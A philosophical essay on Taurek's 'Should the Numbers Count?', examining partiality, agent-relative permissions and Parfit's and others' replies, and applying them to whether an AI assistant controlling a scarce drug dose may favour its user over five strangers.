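# Taurek's partiality cases and whether an AI assistant may favour its user over more people

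## One person or five: the choice and the AI assistant

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, John Taurek (1977) argued that a person who can save either one stranger or five, but not all six, has no duty to save the five just because there are more of them. Most people think there is such a duty. Taurek began with the claim that someone who owns a life-saving drug does no wrong in giving all of it to a person he knows and likes, even if the same drug would have saved five strangers.

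AI assistants raise the same issue. Companies now sell software that spends a user's money and acts through the user's accounts, and what is best for the user may be much worse for a larger number of other people. Whether the assistant may then favour its user depends on whether a permission like the one Taurek claimed for the owner of the drug can cover a machine that carries out the owner's wishes, and on whether a machine could have such a permission itself.

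### The scarce drug

The example is ten years older than Taurek's article. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined doctors about to give a patient a massive dose of a scarce drug that he needs to stay alive. Five more patients arrive, and a fifth of that dose would save each of them. Foot thought the answer was clear: "We feel bound to let one man die rather than many". She compared the case with a hospital ward, which cannot use all its resources on one dangerously ill patient while ambulances bring in the victims of a crash. She took this answer as given and asked why the same arithmetic does not allow doctors to kill one person and make a serum from his body that would save several others.

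Taurek kept the quantities and changed the setting. One of six people needs all of the drug, each of the other five needs a fifth of it, and anyone who goes without will die. But there are no doctors or ward, and the drug belongs to the person choosing, so Taurek soon calls it "my drug". Ownership matters here because patients in a hospital may well have some claim on the hospital's stock, while it is much harder to say what claim five strangers have on a medicine in someone's own cupboard. Taurek also set aside the option of helping nobody, without saying whether that would be wrong, so the only decision left is whom to help.

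The common answer is to save the five. As Taurek reports the reasoning, five innocent deaths are worse than one, and someone who can prevent either but not both must prevent the worse outcome. People who give this answer usually add "other things being equal", because the one might be on the verge of negotiating a lasting peace, or the owner might have promised her the drug.

Taurek rejected the reasoning because each of the six stands to lose his own life, and he could not see how five such losses add up to a greater loss that anybody suffers. In his view, the larger number is not by itself a reason to save the five. If all six were strangers to him, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance.

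Taurek argued that someone moved only by the needs of the six people has no duty to save the five rather than the one. He did not hold that saving the five is wrong or that the one has a better claim, and he allowed that a promise, a contract or a job can bind a rescuer to one side. *Taurek's Three Arguments*, a set of teaching notes on the article, separates charity, which responds to people's needs, from justice, which responds to their rights, and Taurek's thesis concerns charity.

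The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe took a position between his and Foot's. In a short reply that followed Foot's essay in the *Oxford Review*, she thought that none of the five could complain that the doctor had wronged him if the drug went to someone who needed it. Yet she accepted "because they are more" as a perfectly intelligible reason for helping the five. On her view, a rescuer may base his choice on the numbers but does not act badly if he doesn't.

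### Permissions, reasons and duties

Four distinctions do most of the work in these cases.

Taurek claims that the owner is permitted to save his friend, not that he is obliged to, so he would also do nothing wrong by saving the strangers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives the example of saving two people by giving up your own life. If you were obliged to make the sacrifice, refusing would be wrong, but if you were permitted not to make it, you could choose either. *Deontological ethics* (McNaughton and Rawling, 2011) describes a point, hard to locate, at which people have done all that duty demands and may decline to do more, though others will admire them if they go further.

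Reasons and permissions can also depend on who is acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains this with a phone call. Suppose I have a reason to phone a friend. Perhaps the reason is only that the call would make someone happy, in which case I would have had just as much reason to phone a stranger whom it would please equally. Or perhaps it matters that she is *my* friend. The philosopher Thomas Nagel's test is to write the reason out as a general principle, with *p* for the person and *A* for the act:

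- Agent-neutral: if *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
- Agent-relative: if *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

The agent-relative principle has *p* in its condition, so it can give one person a reason that a bystander lacks. Similarly, an agent has an agent-relative permission because of their own stake or ties, so others in the same situation may lack it. Many of those who think the owner may save his friend see his permission this way. They would say that a passer-by who held the same drug and knew none of the six would have to save the five. Taurek denies that even the passer-by has that duty. We can write a principle of the same form for an AI assistant *p*, "if *A* will save *p*'s user, then *p* has reason to promote *A*", but having this form doesn't settle whether the principle is true.

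A special obligation is a duty owed to particular people because of a promise, a contract, a role or a relationship. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, anyone who sees someone slip poison into a stranger's drink should warn her. But if a man has given up alcohol for Lent, in an example also from that entry, only someone who promised to remind him has a duty to speak up when he orders a beer. Unlike a permission, a special obligation doesn't leave you free to choose whether to act. Partiality, which means giving someone's interests more weight because of that person's relation to you, can rest on a permission or a special obligation. The difference matters for a hired helper, who has a duty to look after you if he has promised to, whatever he feels about you.

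Foot distinguished harming people from failing to save them. She thought there was surely something wrong with letting strangers in distant countries starve, as most people do, but that sending them poisoned food was a different thing. She called the duty not to injure negative and the duty to help positive, and thought the negative duty was in general stricter. Doctors who withhold the drug from one patient to save five are choosing whom to aid, whereas doctors who kill him for a serum injure one person to aid others. Whether they aim at his death plays only a minor part in her account, though she allowed that the fact of using someone may settle what we would decide in some cases. In another of her examples, a hospital could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom nobody can move. His death would be only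 a side effect, but Foot still thought the case quite unlike that of the scarce drug. In the drug example, at least as Taurek tells it, whoever goes without the drug dies of the illness rather than being killed by anyone.

### What an AI assistant is

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI assistant as an artificial agent that people instruct in ordinary language, and whose function is to plan and carry out series of actions for its user in the way the user would expect. Asked to book a table for the evening, it may ask about cuisine and location, check the user's calendar, search the web, present options and then fill in the restaurant's form. The definition concerns what the system is supposed to do, so an assistant that malfunctions and sends the wrong email is still an assistant. Gabriel and colleagues also describe its autonomy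 as bounded, since it works out the steps within the scope of the user's goals and should not set and pursue goals of its own. They call it an agent without claiming that it has beliefs or desires.

Such products were on general sale by the end of 2026. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send emails and make purchases through accounts the user gives them access to, and in December the company extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 one (Forlini, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, *Fortune*, 2026). Meta says Muse can open a browser, fill out forms and negotiate for its user (ABC News, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, 2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

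Booking travel is very different from rationing medicine, but an assistant that can book travel can also take the last appointment at a clinic for its user, which leaves somebody else without one.

In ethics an agent is anyone who acts, which is the sense in "agent-relative", but in law an agent is someone who acts for another person, called the principal. For an AI assistant, the principal is the user. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that bargain on people's behalf, uses the legal sense and several of the duties that come with it. One is the duty of loyalty, which requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in matters within the agency. To make loyalty checkable, the test requires that the system never commit the principal to terms worse than the principal's current limit.

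An assistant also deals with people who are not its user. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) argues that researchers have mostly pictured only a user, some tools and a shared goal. That picture does not fit an assistant that phones a company to dispute a bill, because the person who answers wants help too, and helping him may cost the user money. The strangers in Taurek's example, by contrast, are not bargaining with anyone and may not know that the assistant exists. They are clearly third parties, meaning people whom the assistant's conduct affects but who are not its user and have given it no instructions.

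### The dose case

Ana is ill and will die tonight unless she takes a whole dose of a drug. Five strangers will also die tonight unless each of them takes a fifth of a dose. Only one dose is within reach, and Ana's AI assistant controls it. The assistant can send it by courier either to Ana's flat or to the clinic where the five are. Nobody else can help, the medical facts are certain, and nothing about any of the six makes that person's death worse than another's.

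To say that the assistant *controls* the dose is not to say whose dose it is. That can vary, and so can what Ana stands to lose:

- The dose is Ana's. She bought it, and it is in storage under her name.
- Nobody owns the dose. Someone abandoned it, and Ana's assistant gets a courier to it before anyone else does.
- All six people have shares in the dose. They paid into a common stock against just this illness, and Ana's assistant happens to be the one able to release it.
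- The dose is Ana's, but without it she would lose only an arm. The five would still die.

If Ana owns the dose, both her ownership and her need to survive support her claim to it. If she doesn't own it, she has only her need, which the five also have, and an assistant that acted quickly. If she and the strangers own shares in the dose, it is a pooled resource, and they have as good a claim to it as she has. The case where she owns the dose but would lose only an arm without it tests how much the permission to favour her depended on the size of her loss.

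### Whose partiality?

Taurek's example has an owner, a friend and five strangers. There are two places in it where an AI assistant could go.

Suppose Ana is well and owns the dose, and her friend Ben needs all of it. She tells her assistant to send it to him, and the assistant books the courier. Ana is then in the position of the drug's owner in Taurek's example, and Ben is in the position of the friend. The assistant has no clear counterpart there. It acts for Ana by carrying out a choice that is hers to make, so any partiality is hers. The same is true if Ana needs the dose herself and tells the assistant to bring it to her.

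Now suppose that Ana needs the dose but has said nothing because she is asleep or unconscious, and the assistant decides where the courier goes. If it picks her over the five because she is its user, it is in the owner's position and Ana is in the friend's. The assistant is then favouring the user on its own account, meaning that it makes the choice itself and gives her interests extra weight. Developers can build in such a tendency on purpose. *Love for Believable AI* (2026) describes a mechanism that biases an agent toward one particular user, with a fixed cap on that bias and a minimum standard for how the agent treats strangers.

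An assistant that only acts for Ana and one that favours her on its own account can look identical from outside, since either may send the courier to her door. They differ in what they would have done if Ana had asked for the dose to go to the five. The first would have sent it to them. The second would have weighed her survival against her instruction, and its developers would have had to decide which prevails. Some cases fall in between. If Ana told the assistant months ago to "look after my health", it is not obvious whether sending her the dose on that basis follows her instruction or fills a gap in it. Gabriel and colleagues would have an assistant check in with the user before doing something she might not expect, which is usually good advice but can't be followed while she is unconscious.

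Taurek's example applies differently to the two arrangements. In his example, a man owns a drug and has a friend he likes. When Ana sends her dose to Ben, she is the one who owns the drug and likes the recipient, so the question is whether an assistant may help her while five people die. When the assistant takes the owner's place, it needs some right to decide who gets the dose, and Ana has to matter to it somewhat as a friend matters to a person. So the answers may differ. Someone could accept that the assistant does nothing wrong by arranging the delivery to Ben, but deny that it may choose Ana over five strangers when she has said nothing. Someone else could think that the five deaths count against the assistant in both cases.

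## Giving your own drug to a friend instead of five strangers

Taurek calls the person who needs the whole dose David. The owner of the drug knows and likes David, and the other five are strangers. Taurek aimed his first argument at readers who think the owner must save the five if all six are strangers to him, but who also think he does nothing wrong by saving David. Taurek tried to show that anyone who holds the second view has to give up the first.

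Some people reject the second view and think that giving David the drug would be wrong but excusable. They can understand why someone would do it and still think he should have done otherwise. The first argument doesn't work against them, so Taurek answers them separately with a case in which David owns the drug.

### Taurek's argument

We can write the argument out as three premises and two conclusions:

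1. The owner may give all of the drug to David, whom he knows and likes, and let the five strangers die.
2. Knowing and liking David does not oblige the owner to save him.
3. A mere preference for David could not cancel a real duty to save the five.
4. So the owner had no duty to save the five.
5. The five need the drug just as much if David is a stranger too, so the owner has no duty to save them in that case either.

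People who count lives may reply that their rule holds only when other things are equal, and that the owner's liking for David makes them unequal. Taurek thought that liking someone was the wrong kind of fact to make this difference. A peace negotiator's death might be a worse thing to happen than most deaths, but David's death is no worse because the owner likes him. So if the badness of five deaths gives the owner a duty to save the five when all six people are strangers, it gives the same reason to save them when the sixth person is David, and the owner may save David only if something overrides that reason.

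An obligation to David could defeat a duty to save the five, but the second premise rules out such an obligation. Taurek tested this premise with a case in which only David and one stranger need the drug. He would save David, but he would not justify this by saying he was obliged to. He would say that he cared more about David and had no duty to prefer the stranger. An obligation to David would also make it wrong to save the five instead, and hardly anyone who thinks the owner may save David believes that.

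That leaves the owner's preference itself. Taurek imagined the owner telling the five that he would be obliged to give them the drug if he didn't prefer to give it to somebody else. Taurek thought that a duty that gives way to such a preference "must be feeble indeed". Preferences don't normally release people from their duties. If the five had a contract for the drug, nobody would think that the owner's liking for David released him from it.

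Taurek concluded that either it is wrong to save David, or nobody has a duty to save the five instead of him, special obligations aside. He admitted in a footnote that there might be other ways to reconcile the two views, and that he could not go through them all.

### Why David is not the owner's son

The argument needs a case where the owner may save the one but has no special obligation to do so. If David were the owner's son, his regular patient, or someone he had promised to help, a person who thinks the numbers count could easily reply that the owner's special obligation to David outweighs the duty to save the five. We could then learn nothing from the exception about the duty's strength. That reply is much less plausible if David is only an acquaintance.

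The teaching notes *Taurek's Three Arguments* suggest thinking of David as the mailman or an old philosophy teacher. According to the notes, the case would be different if David were a friend, because friends owe each other help and have rights against one another. Taurek was less careful, introducing David as someone he knows and likes but then calling him "a friend" and later "a friend of mine". Most readers will agree more easily that the owner may save David if they picture a friend, and that the tie is too slight to cancel a duty if they picture the mailman.

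### Parfit's reply

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked which of the two we are supposed to picture. Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, set out a different trio of claims for each answer. His claims amount to the following:

| | David is a mere acquaintance | David is someone we love |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | We need not save the five if we would prefer to save someone else. | We need not save the five rather than someone we love. |
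| Irrelevance | Whether we ought to save the five cannot depend on what we prefer. | Whether we ought to save the five cannot depend on whether we would lose nothing by it or lose someone we love. |
| Duty | If we have no preference either way, we ought to save the five. | If we would lose nothing either way, we ought to save the five. |

The three claims in each column cannot all be true, because the permission and the duty together imply that the tie makes a difference. Taurek keeps the first two claims in both columns and rejects the duty. But consistency requires rejecting only one of the three, and it can be a different one in each column.

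Parfit was willing to grant that if David is a mere acquaintance, the owner's preference for saving him can't cancel a duty to save five lives. We then have to give up either the permission to save David or the duty to save the five strangers, and Parfit thought few people would keep the permission. If we keep the duty, the owner should save the five, however much he would like David to live.

If David is someone we love, Parfit kept the permission and the duty but rejected the claim of irrelevance, because losing someone we love would be terrible. Taurek asked how the owner could escape his obligation so easily. That question makes sense when the owner has only a preference, but Taurek could hardly put it to someone who would have to let her husband die. A duty to help strangers may not require so large a sacrifice. Parfit thought a contract might, but he saw no reason why every duty should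 be as demanding.

The permission in this second case is agent-relative, since only the person who would suffer the loss has it. Parfit pointed out that Taurek never discusses such permissions. Taurek's argument succeeds only if there are none.

A year later the legal philosopher Charles Fried took Taurek's side in an exchange with Parfit. In *Correspondence*, Parfit imagined that he could save either one stranger or five, and that either rescue would take a heroic sacrifice. Nobody could criticise him for attempting neither, but he thought he could be criticised for saving the one, for no reason, when the same sacrifice would have saved the five. Similarly, if he could save either Fried's life or Fried's umbrella, each through a heroic sacrifice, he would be free to save neither but could be criticised for saving the umbrella. So a heavy sacrifice does not by itself permit a rescuer to choose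 the smaller group. The permission depends on how much more he would have to sacrifice to save the larger one. A giver who loses nothing whoever gets the drug therefore has no permission of this kind, which will matter for an AI assistant.

### An ordinary friend

Most friends are closer to us than a mailman but less close than a spouse. Suppose Ana is well and owns the dose, and Ben is a friend she has dinner with every few months. If he died, she would be sad for a long time, but her life would go on much as before. May she give him the dose and let the five die?

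Many people would say that you may give your own drug to a friend instead of five strangers. In *Saving the Many or the Few*, Pummer (2022) treats friendship as the clear case, since it is hard to deny that you may favour a friend over three drowning strangers. He then asks how slight the connection could be, but doesn't set a limit. It might be enough that you and the one person wave to each other on the way to work, that you fall in love at first sight, or that you empathise with that person in particular.

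Parfit can account for Ben's case by treating Ana's loss as a matter of degree. The more she would lose, the more strangers she may leave unsaved, and he needs no sharp line between friends and acquaintances. Many people will welcome the implication that Ana might be allowed to save Ben rather than five people but not rather than five thousand. Taurek would toss a coin between one stranger and fifty, and his view sets no number of strangers at which Ana must stop favouring Ben.

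Ana's loss may not be the right thing to measure. Suppose Ben is about to emigrate and both of them expect to lose touch. Ana will then have no more dinners with him whether he lives or dies. If his company is all she stands to lose, she should have less permission to favour him, but that doesn't seem right. Parfit could answer that Ana loses more than Ben's company. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on love counts friends among the people we love, and describes this love roughly as caring about someone as the person she is, for her own sake. If Ana cares about Ben in that way, his death is a loss to her even if he is on another continent. But this brings Parfit closer to Taurek than the table suggests, because Taurek also said that he would save David out of greater concern for him. They would then disagree mainly about whether that concern releases Ana from a duty to save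 the five or whether she never had such a duty.

The teaching notes also suggest that Ana may owe Ben help because he is her friend. Taurek objected that such an obligation would make it wrong for her to save the five, but that follows only if it is stronger than her duty to the five. If the two are about equally strong, she might be free to act on either. This would explain why she may save Ben but doesn't have to, although it is hard to believe that duties to friends and duties to strangers are so evenly matched in most cases.

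So Parfit's division is unstable in intermediate cases, at least as a division into two kinds of people. But I don't think this rescues Taurek's argument. As the tie gets closer, it becomes more plausible that the owner may save David and less plausible that the tie is a mere preference. Taurek needs a case where the owner is clearly permitted to save David and the tie is still too slight to matter. An ordinary friend is the best candidate, but with Ben it looks doubtful that the tie is that slight.

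### Critics who leave the friend out

Two later critics of Taurek argue for saving the five without saying what the drug's owner may do for David. In a footnote to *Save the Five*, Barnett states the argument from partiality, says it is tempting to answer it directly, and then gives a different argument that doesn't require settling how much partiality morality allows.

Barnett starts from the modest premise that we should raise a person's chance of surviving whenever doing so makes no difference to anybody else. Suppose a die roll has sent one of six people to a small island and the other five to a big one, nobody knows who is where, and we have one rescue ship. For any one of the six, a plan that saves her if she is on the big island gives her a 5/6 chance, and a plan that saves her if she is on the small island gives her 1/6. If we could choose between these plans separately for each person,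 there would be 2⁶, or 64, combinations. Any combination that gives someone 1/6 is worse than the one that gives her 5/6 and leaves the others' chances unchanged. The only combination that avoids this gives everyone 5/6, and it amounts to sending the ship to the five.

The argument works while nobody knows who is on which island. If the ship's owner knows only that David is one of the six, he has no conflict, because sending the ship to the big island also gives David his best chance. Once he learns that David is alone on the small island, sending the ship to the five gives David no chance, and Barnett's premise doesn't settle whether he may go to his friend instead. Barnett then argues that the most defensible version of Taurek's view doesn't cover rescues of strangers, which were the cases Taurek had in mind.

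Cohen, in *Don't Count on Taurek*, excludes David by definition, because Cohen discusses only cases in which the rescuer has no partial reasons for saving one group rather than the other. Cohen charges that Taurek's view leads to inconsistent choices, and builds on an example from the philosopher Michael Otsuka. Four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and there are three pills. One pill would restore both arms to any of A, B and C, and more pills would not help them further. The fourth person, Susan, would regain one arm with one pill, both arms with two, and both arms and a leg with three.

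In the first arrangement, A, B and C each get a pill. Moving C's pill to Susan seems wrong, because C would lose two arms and Susan would gain one. If B's pill is moved as well, B loses two arms so that Susan can have her second, and if A's is moved, A loses two arms so that she can have her leg. Each move makes things worse. But someone who refuses to add up different people's losses will compare the last arrangement with the first one person at a time. Susan's three limbs are more than the two anyone else would get, so he will prefer to give her all the pills. His preferences are therefore circular. Cohen thinks Otsuka's version of this argument fails as it stands and offers a repaired one aimed at Taurek in particular.

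If either argument succeeds, Taurek's conclusion about strangers is false, so at least one of his premises is false too. We can't tell which from either argument. Someone who accepts Barnett's or Cohen's conclusion can still hold that Ana may save Ben, but then needs an account like Parfit's of why her tie to him makes a difference.

### Setiya: the same weight for anyone

Parfit had explained why the drug's owner may save someone he loves. In "Love and the Value of a Life" (2014), the MIT philosopher Kieran Setiya defended Taurek by arguing that we could have the same reason to save anyone. Andrew Flynn's *What Is the Point of a Duty of Beneficence?* sets out Setiya's reasoning.

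Setiya thinks that a person's humanity is reason enough to love them, whatever their qualities and even without an existing relationship. Love also involves a readiness to give someone's needs special weight, as a man does when he saves his wife from drowning. If her humanity is enough to justify his love, it is enough to justify that weight. But every stranger has the same humanity, so it would be reasonable for someone who had never met her to give her needs that weight too, and to save her instead of a larger number of people.

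Setiya also argues, without appealing to love, that it is rational to be disposed to save a human being simply because she is in need and the situation is not extraordinary. The husband's disposition can be reasonable without the rest of what love involves, so a stranger could have it too.

Setiya then returns to David, who is now drowning on one side while three strangers drown on the other. He thinks there is "sufficient reason to give priority to the needs of any human being", but not that we have a reason to favour people we know and like. On his view, when you save David you do for him what you might reasonably have done for someone else. If that is right, the permission to save David never depended on your tie to him, and Parfit was wrong to look for the explanation there.

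Setiya's conclusion is weaker than Taurek's. He does not say that we must have this disposition towards anyone, and he allows that it may be just as rational to save more people because they are more. He also allows that the total good at stake may sometimes make it wrong to save the one. Someone who thinks the numbers count can use that concession to argue that four extra deaths matter as much as a judge's oath. A judge may have every reason to love her brother and still may not acquit him because of it, and on this view love doesn't permit the rescuer to save the one either. Setiya's argument makes choosing the one intelligible, but we need a further argument to show that the five had no prior claim to the rescuer's help.

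Flynn instead asks how a rescuer could feel about a complete stranger what a husband feels about his wife without thinking he had lost his mind. He suggests that liking David helps the owner see something that is true of all six people. By empathising with David, the owner grasps that David's need matters and would matter whoever had it. Taurek wrote that he helps people because he takes up their point of view, and five points of view don't add up to a larger one. Flynn criticises Parfit for treating the permission to save David as a bare intuition when Taurek had this reason for it. This reading seems fair to Taurek, but it makes David less important to the argument, as Flynn accepts. If the strangers' needs matter in the same way, we still need a reason why the owner may follow his liking for David instead of tossing a coin.

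It also matters how much the rescuer knows about the people. Pummer describes four strangers in the water, three a mile to the west and one a mile to the east, and a rescuer who can send a team in either direction and knows nothing else. There seems to be no basis for favouring the one, because there is nobody in particular to care about. Setiya later argued for a similar limit. According to the abstract of "Other People" (2023) on PhilPeople's *Kieran Setiya* page, we cannot love people whom we know only by a schematic description, and personal acquaintance makes rational a kind of concern that a description does not. So his defence is much more convincing for strangers in front of us than for names on a list.

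### What the giver needs

Taurek's example relies on three facts about the giver. He owns the drug, so none of the five has a claim on it and he violates nobody's rights by giving it away. He has no special obligation to the five, because he has signed no contract with them and is not an army doctor responsible for their care. And he cares about David, which gives him a preference to act on. Without that preference, Taurek would toss a coin, and on Parfit's account the giver would have no loss to set against the five lives.

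When Ana tells her assistant to send her own dose to Ben, all three facts are true of Ana. The assistant needs no permission of its own to be partial, though it does if it decides for itself to favour Ana over the five.

The assistant controls the dose but does not own it. The dose belongs to Ana, to all six people or to nobody, and being able to book the courier does not give the assistant the right to decide where the courier goes. Ana could give the assistant some discretion, but only over her own property.

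It is debatable whether the assistant owes the five anything special. It has promised them nothing, but its developer may have made commitments to the public, and people can disagree about whether those bind the assistant or only the company. The assistant may also have obligations to Ana because it works for her. If so, it is more like someone under contract to David than someone who likes him.

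The largest dispute is about whether the assistant cares about Ana. Training could make it choose her every time, but a system that cares about nobody could make the same courier booking. Parfit's account requires her death to be a loss to the giver, so a tendency to choose her is not enough. Setiya's account requires a response to Ana's humanity rather than a loss, but the five strangers are human too.

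Taurek also expected the strangers to accept his choice as he would accept theirs "were our roles reversed". A human who owns the drug can say this sincerely, because he might one day be a sick stranger while someone else saves a friend. An assistant will never need the drug, so it can't give the five the same assurance on its own behalf.

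## The owner who keeps the drug, and a helper who acts for him

To persuade readers who think it would be wrong to give David the drug, Taurek changed the case so that David owns it. Suppose the five are strangers to both of you. Would you try to talk him into giving it up?

Taurek imagined trying to persuade David to give up his drug to save five others. You tell David that his death would be very bad but five deaths would be far worse, and that he ought to prevent the worse outcome. David asks, "Worse for whom?" It is worse for him if he dies, and worse for each of the five if they do. He would not expect any of them to die so that he could live, and he asks why they expect it of him. Taurek then imagined one of the five appealing to happiness. This man admits that his own happy future is no reason for David to die, since David can look forward to as much himself. But four more people are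 waiting with him, and their five futures add up to more happiness than David could have in one life. Taurek found this plea comical and outrageous, and he doubted that appealing to the value of five human beings instead of their happiness would improve it.

David's life matters more to him than theirs do, but he does not claim that it is worth more. Taurek also stressed that David wrongs nobody by keeping the drug. None of the five has a claim on it, so they have no claim on it together. If they took it by force they would be murderers, and both you and David would be allowed to fight them off.

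Taurek then asked why he could not do with his own drug what David may do with his. If David's survival matters more to Taurek than the survival of five strangers, and none of them has a claim on the drug, the two cases look alike. He then argued more generally that if a person may spare himself a loss rather than spare someone else another loss, anyone without a special obligation to the contrary may make the same choice on that person's behalf. Taurek called this taking the person's perspective. The principle does not require the helper to own the drug or to like David.

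### From helping David to choosing him

Michael Thompson, the philosopher who wrote the teaching notes *Taurek's Three Arguments*, calls this the Accomplice Argument. His version runs roughly as follows:

1. David may save himself rather than the five.
2. If a person may do something for himself alone, he may also do it with someone's help when he cannot manage it alone.
3. So David and a helper may together save David.
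4. If the two of them may do this together, the helper may simply save David.
5. So a third party may save David rather than the five.

Thompson supports the second premise by arguing that a crime is a crime whether one person or a gang commits it, and that the same should hold for innocent acts. We can add that if David is bedridden and his drug is in a cupboard across the room, it would be odd if he had to die because he needs somebody to pass him the bottle. The permission to save yourself would then belong mainly to people who can move about without help.

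The fourth premise is a much bigger step than it looks. It moves from a case where someone helps David carry out his decision to save himself to one where someone saves David and his decision plays no part. Thompson makes the step look smaller by observing that David joins in whenever a helper brings him the drug, because he drinks it. But the five would drink their shares too. If drinking makes David a partner in his rescue, it would make them partners in theirs, so it can't explain why the helper brought the drug to David instead of to them. And if David is unconscious and gets the drug by injection, he does nothing at all.

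Someone could accept only the first three steps. They would then hold that you may fetch David his own drug, but not that you may pick him over five others when the choice is yours.

### Parfit on whose permission it is

Parfit agreed that David may save himself, but said that this permission is agent-relative, meaning that David has it because he would be saving his own life. A stranger who saved David would not be saving himself, so he could not appeal to that permission.

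Parfit compared three views. Some people think everyone should give equal weight to everyone's welfare, so David should hand over the drug. Most of us think each person may give his own welfare extra weight, but only up to a limit, since nobody may let a stranger die to save an umbrella. Taurek thinks David may favour himself, but only because anyone may favour him. Parfit could think of nobody else who believed this. Taurek agrees with some utilitarians that our duties to strangers can't depend on what we in particular would lose. They conclude from this that David must give up the drug, while Taurek concludes that nobody has to give it to the five.

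Taurek's short defence was that a third party may choose what is best for another person unless it is wrong to take the same interest in that person's welfare as he does himself. Parfit found this ambiguous. If taking the same interest in David means caring about him as much as he cares about himself, then David is someone we love deeply, and the defence does not apply to a choice between strangers. If it means that we may give any stranger the priority he may give himself, the defence only repeats what Taurek had to prove.

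The philosopher Michael Green made a similar diagnosis in his 1998 class notes, *Numbers don't count*. He thought Taurek starts from the special value David's life has to a particular agent and ends with a conclusion about what anyone may do.

I would call it an undefended premise, not a slip. Thompson finds some support for it in Taurek's picture of charity, on which a charitable person takes up the point of view of whoever he is helping and does for them what they would prudently do for themselves if they could. That is an attractive account of why you might pass the bottle to a bedridden man. But a charitable stranger facing six people has six points of view to take up. David's permission to keep his own drug gives the stranger no reason to prefer David's point of view, since each of the other five could also have kept the drug if it had been his.

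In that position Taurek would still toss a coin, since he thought that preferring either side without a reason would look arbitrary. One of Green's students asked whether equal concern for everyone would require the owner of the drug to toss a coin too. Green answered that Taurek lets an owner skip the coin when he wants the drug for himself or a friend, but suspected that this might be a serious inconsistency.

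### A courier and a bystander

In one case, a courier collects David's drug from a warehouse on David's orders and drives it to him. In another, a bystander finds a dose in the road, learns about all six people, and decides on his own to take it to David. Both bring David the drug, and the other five die in either case.

Parfit's objection applies to the bystander, who could save five people without losing anything himself and cannot explain his choice by saying that he wanted to live.

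Parfit's objection doesn't seem to apply to the courier. Parfit asks why someone who loses nothing may keep a drug from five people, but this drug isn't the courier's to keep or give. If he drove to the clinic instead, he would be taking David's medicine without David's consent, which Taurek thinks even the five may not do. The courier may act for David because the drug is David's and David may keep it, so he doesn't need to rely on David's permission to favour himself. David's partiality helps explain why David may keep the drug, but the courier only has to respect that he may.

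The courier also saves one person by delivering the drug, whereas nobody would live if he refused. So even a courier who thinks that numbers count has a reason to deliver it, unless he is prepared to steal it.

Some people would be prepared to drive David's drug to the clinic. A person can have a right that others are still justified in infringing to prevent something much worse. Philosophers call this a lesser-evil justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) illustrates it with a bystander who can turn a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people onto a side track, where it will kill one workman. If saving five lives justifies that, perhaps it also justifies taking David's drug.

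But turning the trolley would save the five even if the side track were empty, whereas the five at the clinic can be saved only with David's drug. In that respect the theft is closer to Foot's example of killing a patient for a serum, although the five would be using David's medicine and not his body. So people who would turn the trolley can still think the courier should keep driving to David's house.

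The courier's defence covers only what belongs to David. Suppose the courier passes five swimmers in trouble and has a rope in the van. David's right to his drug doesn't settle whether the courier may drive on, because the rope and the next half-hour are the courier's own, and he has to justify how he uses them. This problem may come up less often for an AI assistant, which can call the coastguard while it tracks the parcel.

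A harder case lies between the courier and the bystander. David hears about an abandoned dose and sends a messenger to get it. The messenger is following David's orders, but the dose doesn't belong to David. If David had reached it first, many people would let him keep it because his life was at stake. Whether the messenger may take it for him depends on whether David can pass that permission to someone else.

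### The dispute over defending someone else

Philosophers who write about self-defence have argued over the same question in harsher cases, where the helper has to kill someone. Davis (1984), in *Abortion and Self-Defense*, considered a woman whose pregnancy will kill her. Davis thought several writers had been much too confident in saying that if she may defend herself, a doctor may obviously help her.

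Davis used an example with two mountain climbers, a man and a woman. A rockslide knocks the man off his ledge, and he is falling towards the woman. If he lands on her ledge, he will survive but crush her. She can tug on his rope and deflect him, but then he will fall to his death. Neither has done anything wrong. Davis thought that the woman may tug the rope because her life has a special value *to her*. For the same reason, the man may try to land on her ledge.

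Suppose a stranger can reach the rope. If the woman's permission obliged him to help her, the man's permission would oblige him to help the man, and he can't do both. Davis also doubted that her permission even allows the stranger to help her, because he doesn't have her reason. She cannot go on living if she dies, whereas he could, though he might not want to. The falling man's claim is just as strong as hers, so the stranger would need some further reason to take her side, and perhaps he should toss a coin instead.

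Davis made an exception for people with a special tie to one of the climbers. They may be permitted or even obliged to take that climber's side. She also believed that the doctor may perform the abortion, but that the justification has to come from something stronger than the woman's permission to prefer her own life.

On the opposing view, a third party may do for a victim whatever she may do in her own defence. The philosopher Jonathan Parry describes this view in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*. He suggests that Judith Jarvis Thomson may have held it, since she wrote that the two permissions go "hand-in-hand".

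Jonathan Quong starts from much the same idea as Davis but is more permissive. In an interview for Public Ethics Radio's *Episode 21, Jon Quong on Self-Defense* (2012), he said that morality has to leave people some room to give their own lives more weight than those lives have impersonally. He discussed a careful driver whose car skids on ice towards a pedestrian. Some philosophers think that the driver has lost his right not to be killed, because he knew that driving carries a small risk. On that view, an onlooker could defend only the pedestrian. Quong disagreed and held that the two are morally on a par. If so, an onlooker who may act at all could side with either of them. Davis, by contrast, thinks that equal claims leave an onlooker without a good enough reason to choose.

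Neither of them mainly discusses a helper sent by one side, but Bazargan-Forward takes up that case in *Vesting Agent-Relative Permissions in a Proxy*. The paper argues that you can "vest" such a permission in a proxy, who may then do on your behalf what would otherwise be wrong for her. The obvious objection is that an agent-relative permission refers to one particular person and so can give nobody else a reason. Bazargan-Forward replies by examining the structure of rights in general, and concludes that we even have a right to vest these permissions in others.

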